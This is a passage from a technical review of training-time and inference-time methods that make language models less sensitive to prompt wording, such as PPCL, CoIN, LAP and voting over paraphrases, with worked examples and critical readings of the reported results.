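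The conflict was strongest in the first layers. In Llama3.1-8B, the share of weights with a conflict fell by about 23 percentage points from the first layer to the last. This makes sense if the early layers process the words of the prompt and the later ones work more with its meaning.

The gradients agreed fairly well overall. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.54, and even the least similar pairs averaged close to 0.3. The 57% figure exaggerates the disagreement because a weight counts as conflicting even if only one template pushes it in the opposite direction from the others. If five templates pushed each weight up or down at random, 94% of the weights would count as conflicting. The shortening isn't separate evidence of a problem, because the mean of five equally long gradients with an average similarity of 0.54 is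 always about 20% shorter than each of them.

Every batch also averages over different questions under the same template, but Sadrieh and Štefánik don't report how often those questions conflict. So it isn't clear that differences in wording are an unusual source of conflict.

They argue that training on one template at a time avoids the problem because conflicting gradients never occur in the same batch, but this mostly spreads the conflict over time. In the example, three separate updates of +0.6, +0.4 and −0.7 move the weight by +0.3 in total, as do three updates of +0.1. The two are not exactly equivalent in practice, because each update changes the next gradient and the training software rescales the steps.

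Putting all wordings in one batch might also do worse for the simpler reason that the batch then contains fewer different examples. If a batch holds 60 prompts and each example takes up six, each update uses only ten different examples. Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiment can't separate this effect from that of conflicting gradients.

### Keeping only the majority direction

In the thesis, Sadrieh tries to remove the conflict with two new methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE. Both adapt techniques for merging separately trained models into one.

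Prompt-TIES calculates a gradient for each template and combines them in three steps:

1. It sets the smallest 20% of the entries in each gradient to zero, since these are the least likely to matter.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining entries and keeps the sign of the total.
3. It averages only the entries with that sign.

For the weight with changes of +0.6, +0.4 and −0.7, the total is +0.3, so the positive direction wins. Assuming that the first step removes none of the three, the method ignores −0.7 and takes the mean of the others:

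$$\frac{0.6+0.4}{2}=+0.5$$

The weight moves five times as far as it would with the plain mean. The "majority" depends on the size of the changes, not the number of templates. If the changes were +0.2, +0.1 and −0.7, the total would be −0.4, so the single large negative change would outweigh the two positive ones.

Prompt-DARE replaces only the first step. It drops each entry at random with a probability of 20%, whatever its size, and divides the rest by 0.8 so that the expected value of each stays the same. This can reverse the result for a single weight. If the method drops +0.4, the other two entries become +0.75 and −0.875, and the result is negative. In this example, the result would be negative about 29% of the time.

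Both methods need extra memory because the software has to hold a gradient for every template at once. With five templates, that is five times the usual amount, so Sadrieh divides the gradients among several processors.

The table shows the two small models' results on the unfamiliar tasks. The last column is the average variance within questions, counting only questions that the model could solve in at least one wording.

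| Model and method | Average score | Worst template | Variance within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B, all in one batch | 0.504 | 0.289 | 0.119 |
| Llama3.2-1B, one at a time | 0.540 | 0.369 | 0.115 |
| Llama3.2-1B, Prompt-TIES | 0.500 | 0.304 | 0.067 |
| Llama3.2-1B, Prompt-DARE | 0.481 | 0.331 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, all in one batch | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.111 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one at a time | 0.539 | 0.416 | 0.124 |
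| Qwen3-0.6B, Prompt-TIES | 0.541 | 0.440 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Prompt-DARE | 0.540 | 0.441 | 0.056 |

The new methods cut the variance within questions by 44% to 50% compared with putting all wordings in one batch and averaging. The average score dropped only slightly for Qwen3-0.6B, but on Llama3.2-1B, both methods scored clearly lower than training on one template at a time. They also helped the worst template less on Llama3.2-1B, possibly because wordings in the minority of the vote on a weight have no effect on how that weight changes.

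The near-halving of variance depends heavily on what counts as a solved question. Sadrieh sets the threshold at a Rouge-L score of 0.375, which a wrong answer can reach if it shares enough words with the right one. An appendix to the thesis reports smaller reductions on Llama3.2-1B, 25% for Prompt-TIES and 29% for Prompt-DARE, when a question counts only if the model answered at least one wording perfectly. The rest of the apparent improvement came from questions that the model answered consistently but never perfectly.

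The improvement was even smaller under rank classification, where Prompt-TIES lowered the variance by 11% on Llama3.2-1B and by 2% on Qwen3-0.6B. The models' written answers became more consistent, but their preferences between the options still changed almost as much with the wording as before.

Sadrieh also compared answers to six questions about causes and effects, each asked in seven wordings. These were the questions on which the answers of the Llama3.2-1B model from shuffled training varied most. That model got 20 of the 42 answers right. The Prompt-TIES model got 29 right and gave the same answer to every wording of four questions. For one of those four, the answer was wrong every time. The prompt said that a couple got engaged, and the model answered that they took some time apart. The comparison favours Prompt-TIES because the questions were chosen for the first model's inconsistency,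 and almost any other model would look more consistent on them.

### The 8B models and beyond

The advantage mostly disappeared on the larger models. On Llama3.1-8B, Prompt-TIES still had 23% less variance within questions than the all-in-one-batch schedule, but a consistency loss did better. On Qwen3-8B, Prompt-TIES had slightly more variance than that schedule, and Prompt-DARE had only slightly less.

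Sadrieh attributes this result to LoRA. Earlier work on merging found that separately trained sets of LoRA weights don't line up, so combining them weight by weight works badly. This may not apply here, because the gradients from all the templates are computed for the same LoRA weights at the same point in training. Model size is another possible reason, since the 8B models were already far steadier, with a variance of about 0.03 before any merging, which left less variance to remove. Every large model used LoRA and no small one did, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Training a small model with LoRA would help test this and take little compute.

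The Qwen3-8B results need extra caution. Sadrieh trained Llama3.1-8B's output layer but not Qwen3-8B's, and suspects that this explains several of Qwen3-8B's odd results.

Neither the comparison nor the thesis repeats each training run with different random starting conditions, so their significance tests account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between runs. Some of the datasets are also very small. One has 56 questions but counts as much towards the final score as another with 10,003, so a few changed answers can noticeably shift the worst-template score.

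Most of the test answers are a word or a short phrase, and the templates contain no typos. Training on many wordings might help more with long answers, because their form is less rigid, or less, because the wording can affect more of the answer. PAFT and the two later studies also use no model larger than 8 billion parameters and don't train beyond instruction tuning. Developers of commercial assistants usually add reinforcement learning afterwards, which trains the model using scores for its answers to prompts. That stage could strengthen or undo any resilience the model has gained.

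## Training objectives that penalise dependence on wording

When a model is trained on many wordings of the same request, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) depends only on how probable the model makes the right response to each prompt. The calculation does not include the fact that the prompts have the same meaning.

Several methods change the training objective to make a model less dependent on wording. Some penalise the model for answering equivalent prompts differently, and others for representing them differently internally. A third group finds the versions of a prompt on which the model performs worst and trains on those.

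### Penalising different answers

Qiang, Nandi and colleagues developed a consistency loss for voice assistants in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024). An assistant given the request "wake me up at five am this week" must recognise that the user wants an alarm and pick out the time and date. Users phrase such requests in many ways, and speech recognition sometimes replaces a phrase with one that sounds similar.

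Their method, PPCL, trains on pairs of requests. One is the original and the other is an altered version with synonyms, a paraphrase or a sound-alike phrase. A filter removes altered versions that no longer match the original. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{altered}}+\lambda_3\,\text{JS}$$

The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy losses, which get smaller as the right response becomes more probable. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the model's output probabilities are for the two versions. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average, then

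$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and about 0.693 when they don't overlap at all.

Suppose a model gives "spam" and "not spam" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under one wording, and 0.6 and 0.4 under another. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so

$$\text{JS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.75}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.25}\right)+\frac{1}{2}\left(0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.75}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.25}\right)\approx 0.063$$

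The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

The divergence is also zero when the two distributions are identical but wrong. If the email is spam and the model gives "spam" a probability of 0.1 under both wordings, the penalty is zero, and only the cross-entropy terms, 2.3 nats each, push the model towards the right answer.

The penalty can temporarily work against accuracy. In the first example, the model can reduce the divergence by becoming more confident under the worse wording or less confident under the better one. With all three weights set to 1, the penalty strengthens the push towards "spam" by about 21% under the worse wording and weakens it by about 49% under the better one.

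For synonyms and sound-alikes, PPCL compares the probabilities at each position of the output and averages the divergences. A paraphrase can change the length of the output, so for paraphrases PPCL first averages each version's probabilities over all positions and then compares the averages. This ignores order, so a confident model would get the same average whether it labels a time and then a date or the reverse.

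On three benchmarks of requests to assistants, PPCL recovered an average of 59% of the accuracy that models lost on altered requests when recognising what users wanted, and 69% when picking out details. If an alteration had cut accuracy from 95% to 85%, recovering 59% of the loss would bring it back to about 91%. PPCL also did better than just adding altered requests to the training data, and used only a tenth as many.

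These results cover a narrow set of tasks, and the test used the same three kinds of altered request as the training. They show that a model can learn to ignore the kinds of alteration it was trained on when the task is also one it was trained on.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes a method that trains a model's answer under one prompt format to match its answer under another. Either format can supply the target answer. Sadrieh describes another method, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a few numerical inputs added to the prompt.

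### Copying the model's own answers

PPCL needs the right response to every training prompt. Cao and colleagues tried a version that doesn't, called swarm distillation. They paraphrased 10,000 prompts from a public training set. For each request, the method picks two wordings at random and trains the model to answer the second as it answered the first.

To decide when to stop training, they measured how much the probability of the same answer varied between wordings. This variation fell at first, and they stopped when it began to rise. The check doesn't require knowing the right answers either.

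The table shows the scores on RobustAlpacaEval before and after training.

| Model | Average | Worst | Best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 19.52 → 19.31 | 5.42 → 3.89 | 43.54 → 40.27 | 13.32 → 12.72 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 23.97 → 22.09 | 4.83 → 5.99 | 52.05 → 47.78 | 16.25 → 14.30 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 29.18 → 26.44 | 9.38 → 7.99 | 54.86 → 50.15 | 15.61 → 14.83 |

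The scores became less spread out, but the average fell for all three models and the worst score fell for two of them. For the 70B model, the average fell by a larger proportion than the standard deviation, so the spread grew relative to the average.

The 7B model became more consistent mainly by losing its advantage on the original wording. Its score on the original requests fell from 25.61 to 18.29, while its average over the ten paraphrases rose only from 18.9 to 19.4.

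Cao and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to their own answers, which may be worse than those in their original training data. The random choice of wordings probably contributes too, because the worse answer of a pair is as likely to be used as the training example as the better one. A developer could use a judge to pick the better answer of each pair, but the judge's mistakes would then enter the training data.

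### Aligning internal representations

Contrastive alignment works on a model's hidden states instead of its answers. Sadrieh cites earlier work that found models tend to group prompts by shared words rather than by meaning. For example, "Is this email spam?" followed by an advert shares most of its words with "Is this email spam?" followed by an invoice, but the two need different answers. "Would you call this message junk?" followed by the same advert shares fewer words with the first prompt but asks the same thing.

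*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024) introduced CoIN, a method that pulls equivalent prompts together and pushes apart prompts that look similar but mean different things. It adds a contrastive loss to the ordinary one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

For a prompt with hidden state $h$, an equivalent prompt with state $h^+$ and a different prompt with state $h^-$, a standard contrastive loss is

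$$-\ln\frac{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau}+e^{\cos(h,h^-)/\tau}}$$

The cosine measures how similar the directions of two hidden states are, and a small $\tau$ magnifies differences between cosines. With $\tau=0.05$, the loss is about 0.13 if the equivalent prompt has a cosine of 0.9 and the non-equivalent one 0.8. If the cosines were swapped, the loss would be about 2.13, and training would push the model strongly to correct the order.

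*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* reports that CoIN made models more robust to changes in characters, words and whole sentences. It also notes that its experiments covered a limited range of datasets, models and tasks, and that training used only paraphrases as equivalent prompts. Later researchers added a contrastive loss to reinforcement learning, or applied it only to the layers that changes in wording affect most.

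### Do the extra losses beat plain training?

Sadrieh and Štefánik compared training methods, including PPCL and CoIN, on unfamiliar tasks. The table compares the Rouge-L scores of these two methods with those of plain training on several templates in random order.

| Model | Average, plain | Average, PPCL | Average, CoIN | Worst template, plain | Worst template, PPCL | Worst template, CoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
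| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.554 | 0.521 | 0.529 | 0.406 | 0.368 | 0.392 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.511 | 0.310 | 0.316 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.668 | 0.659 | 0.673 | 0.485 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.642 | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.530 |

They conclude that the extra complexity is hard to justify. The results for the small models clearly support this. Training these models on one template at a time gave worst scores of 0.449 and 0.363, well above those from PPCL or CoIN.

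The results for the larger models are more favourable to the extra losses. CoIN had the highest average of any method on Qwen3-8B, but it beat plain shuffling by only 0.005. On Llama3.1-8B, CoIN was the only method using several templates that didn't lower the worst score below the 0.519 obtained by training on a single template.

PPCL scored higher than the plain methods on Llama3.1-8B when the software ranked the answer options instead of scoring written answers. Its average accuracy was 58.7%, compared with at most 56.4% for the plain methods, and its worst-template accuracy was 48.7%, compared with at most 45.8%.

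These exceptions could mean that the extra losses work better on larger models, but two models trained once each aren't enough to show that, and LoRA could also explain them.

Differences in tuning may also have affected the comparison. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate for every model and method, but they tuned the weight of PPCL's penalty only on the small models and took CoIN's settings from the original work.

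A heavier penalty did not reliably improve PPCL's results. In the tuning runs for Qwen3-0.6B, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 raised the worst score from 0.349 to 0.367 but lowered the average from 0.509 to 0.495. At a weight of 100, the worst score fell to 0.110 and the average to 0.353, presumably because training favoured agreement so heavily that the model hardly learned the tasks.

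PPCL and CoIN also had less training data, because both require every wording of an example to have the same expected answer. Ten of the 48 datasets had too few suitable templates and were left out. The reduction probably made little difference, since models trained with plain shuffling scored nearly as well with the reduced data as with the full data.

### Why the effect did not carry over

Sadrieh and Štefánik then checked whether each method had changed the quantity in its loss. For CoIN, they measured how much more similar the hidden states were when the same question appeared in different templates than when the questions differed.

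At the end of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, this difference was between 0.74 and 0.79 for CoIN and at most 0.063 for every other method. CoIN lost most of this advantage at the end of the prompt, where the difference on Llama3.2-1B was 0.21 for CoIN and 0.26 for training on one template at a time.

It matters where in the text a training objective compares hidden states, because a language model processes text from left to right and the hidden state at the end of an answer can't influence how the model wrote that answer. In training, the model is given the prompt and the right answer together, so it can learn to group the completed pairs without learning to group the prompts, which are all it has to work with when someone uses it.

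A contrastive loss at the last token of the prompt would target the problem more directly, but the comparison doesn't include one. CoIN had its best average on Qwen3-8B, where its difference at the end of the prompt was 0.051, more than double the next-best method's 0.022. The larger difference might explain that average, but it can't explain CoIN's strong worst score on Llama3.1-8B, where the difference was no larger than with plain training.

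PPCL had a different problem. The next table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between templates at the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. The familiar tasks are the ones used in training, but with new questions.

| Model | Familiar: single | Familiar: shuffled | Familiar: PPCL | Unfamiliar: single | Unfamiliar: shuffled | Unfamiliar: PPCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.126 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
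| Llama3.2-1B | 0.109 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.070 | 0.084 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.145 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.069 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.114 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.062 |

On familiar tasks, plain shuffling cut the divergence by 60% to 78% compared with training on a single template, which left little for PPCL to remove. PPCL reached the lowest divergence of any method on the two Llama models, but its advantage was small and mostly disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. On those tasks, the two small models had higher divergence after PPCL than after training on a single template.

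Low divergence didn't guarantee good answers either. On Llama3.2-1B, training on a single template gave the lowest divergence on unfamiliar tasks but also the lowest worst-template score, 0.210.

### Searching for the hardest wording

Training can also target the worst wording directly. Let $W(x)$ be the set of prompts equivalent to $x$, let $y$ be the right response and let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights. The objective is

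$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in W(x)}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x',y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss among the equivalent prompts, and the outer minimum means that training adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training data.

Nobody can test every wording of a request, and it is hard to predict which ones will make a model fail. Latent adversarial training therefore changes the model's hidden states instead of the words. It adds a list of numbers $\delta$, called a perturbation, to the hidden states after one layer, and looks for the perturbation of limited size that worsens the model's output most. But this perturbation may not correspond to any prompt with the same meaning. For example, it could turn a question about spam into one about something else.

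Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, or LAP, is Fu and Barez's attempt to keep the meaning fixed. It needs no written paraphrases. For each training prompt, it works as follows:

1. It calculates the loss on the right response without a perturbation, $J_0$, and with one, $J_\delta$.
2. It freezes the model's weights and makes the perturbation larger, with a penalty if the two losses differ by more than a small margin $\varepsilon$. It repeats this several times and raises the penalty whenever the difference is too large.
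3. It freezes the perturbation and adjusts the weights to lower $J_\delta$.

The inner loop in the second step therefore solves

$$\max_\delta\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad|J_\delta-J_0|\leq\varepsilon$$

Some training examples skip the perturbation and go through ordinary fine-tuning.

The inner loop here looks for the largest perturbation, whereas the min-max objective looks for the most harmful one, and the constraint limits how much that perturbation can raise the loss. Fu and Barez reason that a paraphrase with the same meaning will rarely raise the loss by much. But the wordings that cause trouble are the ones that do, so the constraint rules out the cases the method is meant to fix.

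The largest margin in their analysis of the inner loop was 0.1. If the loss is averaged per token, as is usual, a perturbation within that margin lowers the typical probability of each token in the correct response by at most about 10%. By comparison, in Chatterjee and colleagues' tests, changing the template typically changed the probability of a Llama-2-7b response by a factor of about 3 per token.

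The perturbations may still help by teaching the model to give the same answer over a wider range of hidden states. The table compares LAP with other training methods on RobustAlpacaEval. Augmentation adds 10,000 paraphrased prompts to the training data, and consistency distillation trains the model to answer one wording of a prompt as it answered another.

| Method | Llama-3-8B average | Llama-3-8B worst | Mistral-7B average | Mistral-7B worst | Llama-2-13B average | Llama-2-13B worst |
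|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.39 | 1.44 | 12.62 | 0.01 | 13.24 | 0.04 |
| Augmentation | 13.75 | 1.77 | 12.38 | 1.64 | 13.34 | 2.50 |
| Consistency distillation | 11.64 | 3.09 | 10.50 | 1.00 | 12.99 | 1.36 |
| Latent adversarial training | 14.98 | 2.04 | 12.06 | 1.38 | 13.81 | 2.50 |
| LAP | 15.48 | 1.99 | 14.05 | 1.59 | 14.08 | 4.01 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, LAP raised the worst score by 0.55, 1.58 and 3.97 points on the three models. It had the highest average of these methods on all three, but the highest worst score only on Llama-2-13B. Consistency distillation lowered the average on every model, as swarm distillation had in Cao and colleagues' experiments, but here it did raise the worst scores.

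The gains in the worst score amount to very few requests. Llama-3-8B's gain of 0.55 points is equivalent to about half a request out of 100, and Llama-2-13B's gain of 3.97 points is equivalent to about 1.6 requests in a test of only 40. Two other methods scored exactly 2.50 in that test, which is what a model would get if it won one request under every wording and lost each of the other 39 under at least one.

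The models also generated text with random sampling, at a temperature of 1, so every worst score partly reflects unlucky samples as well as the prompt's wording. LAP's two conflicting worst scores on Llama-3-8B are another reason for caution.

LAP did much better when Fu and Barez added further training on pairs of better and worse answers. Llama-3-8B then averaged 31.53, compared with 24.61 without LAP. The best score rose by about 10 points but the worst rose only from 4.83 to 5.12, so LAP widened the gap between good and bad wordings.

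General ability showed little sign of damage. Average accuracy across six standard tests of knowledge and common sense rose from 59.86% to 60.43% for Llama-3-8B and fell from 58.72% to 58.36% for Mistral.

### Training a model to find bad paraphrases

*Hallucination-R1* trains one language model to paraphrase factual questions so that another model gets them wrong. The paraphrases can then serve as training data. Because they are text, a person can read them, unlike perturbations to a model's internal representations.

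The training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several paraphrases of a question, and each receives a reward. Training makes the paraphrases with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable.

The first stage rewards the model for paraphrases that keep the question's meaning and differ from the others in their group. If an LLM judge decides that the meaning has changed, the reward is zero. Without this stage, the model would produce so many faulty paraphrases that it would have few successes to learn from.

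The second stage uses questions that a small target model, Qwen2.5-3B, can answer in their original form. If the paraphrase leads the target to a wrong answer, it earns an extra reward of 1 or 2, depending on how wrong the answer is. If the target still answers correctly, the paraphrase earns nothing.

The larger version of the paraphrasing model also caused errors in models that it hadn't trained against. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, one paraphrase per question led GPT-5 to a wrong answer on 9.9% of the questions it had got right. With five paraphrases per question, at least one led to a wrong answer on 26.0%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%.

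GPT-5's errors seem to have been concentrated on certain questions. If each paraphrase had an independent 9.9% chance of causing an error, GPT-5 would have answered about 41% of the questions wrong at least once in five attempts.

Some of these errors probably have nothing to do with wording. The test keeps only questions that a model answered correctly, and Qwen2.5-3B answered just 21% of SimpleQuestions correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and the model could have got those questions wrong even if asked again in the same words.

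The same type of judge, DeepSeek-V3, decides whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning in both training and testing. A model trained to satisfy one judge may learn to exploit its mistakes by making small changes in meaning that the judge misses. A different judge, or people, should check the paraphrases before a developer trains on them. *Hallucination-R1* presents further analyses as evidence that changes in meaning don't account for the failures.

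In what *Hallucination-R1* calls a lightweight study, fine-tuning on the generated paraphrases improved accuracy on reworded questions. This addresses only short factual questions with known answers. An open-ended request, such as one for advice or a story, has no single right answer for the judge to check.

### Rewarding similar answers

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to a language model's prompt. Wording can affect both the search and the model's answer. If two bank customers use different words to ask how to close a savings account, the system might find different documents for each, and the model might answer differently even when the documents are the same.

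*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measured separately how rewording a question changes the documents retrieved and how it changes Llama-3.1-8B's answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, two wordings of a question typically shared only two or three of the five documents retrieved for each. A judge scored the answers' consistency at 77.8 out of 100, which rose to 88.5 when every wording came with the same documents.

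Across the study's six question sets, between half and three quarters of the inconsistency remained when the documents were held constant, so a better search system would solve only part of the problem.

The proposed remedy also uses GRPO. The model writes $g$ answers to each of $n$ paraphrases of a question. The reward for answer $j$ to paraphrase $i$ is its average similarity to all the answers to the other paraphrases:

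$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u\neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\text{sim}(o_{ij},o_{um})$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the answer and $\text{sim}$ is its similarity to another answer. The study measures similarity with BLEU, which counts matching words and short phrases. BLEU takes little compute, but it can score "fifty years" and "50 years" as quite different, so a model can earn a higher reward by standardising its phrasing as well as its facts.

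The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct unless the developer adds a term for that. Suppose 70% of the answers to the other wordings give the same wrong date and 30% give the right one. If similarity is 1 for matching dates and 0 otherwise, the wrong date gets a reward of 0.7 and the right one gets 0.3. Training would then make the wrong date more common. A model that always replied "I don't know" would get the maximum reward because its answers would all match.

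For questions with known answers, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* combines a reward for similarity between answers with a reward for accuracy. It reports that this made answers more consistent and kept or improved accuracy with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Long answers had no reference to check against, so the study used only the similarity reward for them. It reports gains there too, but warns that a model can be consistent and unhelpful.

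### What each method costs

None of these methods makes the finished model slower or more expensive to use. They differ in the data they need and the work they add to training.

| Method | Needs right answers | Needs reworded prompts | Main extra work in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCL | Yes | Yes | A second version of each prompt |
| Swarm distillation | No | Yes | Writing answers for the model to copy |
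| CoIN | Yes | Yes | Comparing equivalent and different prompts |
| LAP | Yes | No | Several rounds of adjusting each perturbation |
| Group-similarity rewards | No | Yes | Writing many answers to each question |

PPCL adds little computation for a developer who already trains on several wordings, because the model processes those prompts anyway and only the divergence is extra. LAP doesn't need paraphrased data, but each round of its inner loop requires another pass through part of the network. With ten rounds, an example could take roughly ten times as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning.

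Group-similarity rewards probably require the most computation. With five paraphrases and six answers to each, the model writes 30 answers for every training question, and calculating the rewards directly takes 720 comparisons. Comparing each answer with two answers from each of two other paraphrases would reduce this to 120 comparisons, but the model would still have to write all 30 answers.

A developer who tries any of these losses should hold out some whole tasks for testing and compare the results with those from plain training on the same wordings. Testing on new questions from the training tasks isn't enough, because PPCL looked successful on those for both Llama models.

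## Methods applied when the model is used

A developer can also change the software around a model without changing the model's weights. That software might reword the user's prompt, send the model several wordings and combine the results, or correct the model's output. These methods work with models that someone else trained, but most of them require extra computation for every question.

### Voting over several wordings

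Cao and colleagues tested a voting method on RobustAlpacaEval. It works as follows:

1. The system takes several wordings of a request, in this case the benchmark's eleven.
2. For each wording, the model calculates how probable each possible next token of the answer is.
3. The system averages these probabilities over the wordings and uses the averages to choose a token.
4. It adds the token to the answer under every wording and returns to step 2 until the answer is complete.

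If $X$ is the set of wordings and $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, the probability of the next token $y_i$ is

$$P(y_i\mid X,y_{<i})=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}P(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Suppose three wordings of the spam question give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the answer most likely starts with "Yes". The model then continues from "Yes" under all three wordings, including the one that would have led to "No".

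| Model | Average without voting | Worst | Best | Voting, every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 19.52 | 5.42 | 43.54 | 22.35 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 23.97 | 4.83 | 52.05 | 17.26 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 31.36 |

With voting, the 70B model's worst score rose from 9.38 to 31.36 and its best fell from 54.86 to 31.36. The two are equal because all eleven wordings now lead to the same answer. Any method that gives one answer to every wording closes this gap, so the average score is a better test of whether voting helps. The average rose by 2 to 3 points on two models and fell by 6.71 on the 13B model, a drop that Cao and colleagues don't explain. The test used 100 requests and had no error bars, so the two gains could be due to chance.

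The test also assumes that the system has the same eleven wordings whichever one the user types. A real system would have to write its own paraphrases, so two users who started from different wordings would get different sets. Their answers could still differ, though probably less than without voting. A more realistic test would generate new paraphrases from each wording, vote within each set, and take the worst result.

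Voting helps when most wordings lead to a good answer and does harm when most lead to a bad one. Model B, the imaginary model from the section on measurement, answers two questions correctly in two of three wordings and two others in only one. If these are yes-or-no questions, a majority vote gives every user the right answer to the first two and the wrong answer to the last two. Average accuracy stays at 50%, while worst-prompt performance rises from 0% to 50%. But users whose wording would have led to a right answer on the last two questions now get a wrong one, and rephrasing is less likely to help.

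### Voting with newer models

For short answers, a system can give the model several paraphrases of a prompt and return the most common answer, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. A related method, self-consistency, runs the same prompt several times and takes a vote. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, distinguishes the two methods.

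Self-consistency reduces random variation between runs, but it can't correct for a wording that usually produces a wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that more samples only reinforce the error when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a model answers one wording of a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote over five runs is correct only 32% of the time.

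Most of the recent results concern self-consistency, in which a model answers several times and the final answer is chosen by vote. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), voting over eight answers instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for others. The reasoning models were already about 95% accurate, so they had less room to improve. In both groups, voting removed between a fifth and just over a third of the errors made with a single answer.

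*Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger average gain of six points, with improvements in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark. For models that reason at length, much of the benefit came from questions on which a single run had reached its token limit before answering. Fixing that problem directly would take less compute than voting.

Voting is harder when answers are open-ended, because two good answers rarely match. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tested having a small model choose the most consistent of its own answers. With eight answers to choose from, quality rose by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.15 to 0.53). With 32 answers, the gain was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Grouping similar answers and choosing from the largest group gave no clear benefit with any number of answers. In one check,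 all the answers fell into a single group, so choosing the largest group did not rule any out.

Only the Llama-2 results address whether people who word a request differently would get equally good answers, and those models are now several generations old.

### Rewriting the prompt first

A method that takes less computation is to rewrite the prompt once and answer only the new version. Cao and colleagues tested a form of this called self-refinement, in which the model rewrites the prompt according to its own preferences. It lowered the average score by 10.04 points on the 7B model, 13.15 on the 13B model and 13.53 on the 70B model. The 70B model's worst score fell from 9.38 to 1.02. These models were poor at identifying which of two wordings would work better, so they had little basis for improving a prompt.

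A rewriter can also explain its changes or answer the question instead of rewording it, as Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026) sometimes saw in *TAPR*. They made their rewriter return the new prompt in a fixed format and trained it with reinforcement learning. The reward was based on LLM judges' ratings of how clear the new prompts were, how well they kept the original meaning, and how good a second model's answers were.

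On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B was 56.3% accurate with the plain instruction "Answer the question." Accuracy fell to 48.8% when an untrained Phi-4-mini rewrote the instruction, and was 59.2% when the trained Phi-4-mini did. The gain over the plain instruction is small for a test of 1,000 questions and a single training run, but the drop from untrained rewriting is clearer. The test started from only one instruction per dataset, so it doesn't show whether rewriting makes a model less sensitive to how different people word a request.

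Rewriting looks more promising when the rewriter has extra information. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026), rewriting questions with relevant background material that didn't contain the answer usually raised overall accuracy on a benchmark and rarely lowered it. Giving the answering model the same material with the original question didn't help. The same benefit shouldn't be expected when a system has only the user's prompt.

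Rewriting can also make a good prompt worse. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) studied search queries, where the effect is easier to measure. Rewriting lowered the quality of search results by 9.0% on a dataset of well-phrased queries, because it replaced useful terms with less useful ones, and raised it by 5.1% on a dataset of poorly phrased queries. A simple rule for deciding which queries to rewrite avoided the worst losses but didn't reliably do better than leaving every query alone.

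### Calibration

A prompt can make a model favour one answer whatever the input. For example, one wording of a spam filter's instruction might make the model more likely to label any email "spam". Calibration estimates this bias and corrects for it.

*Batch Calibration* (2023) introduced a version that estimates the bias from a batch of $B$ inputs. For each class $y$, it subtracts the average log probability over the batch from the log probability for the current input $x$, and picks the class with the highest result:

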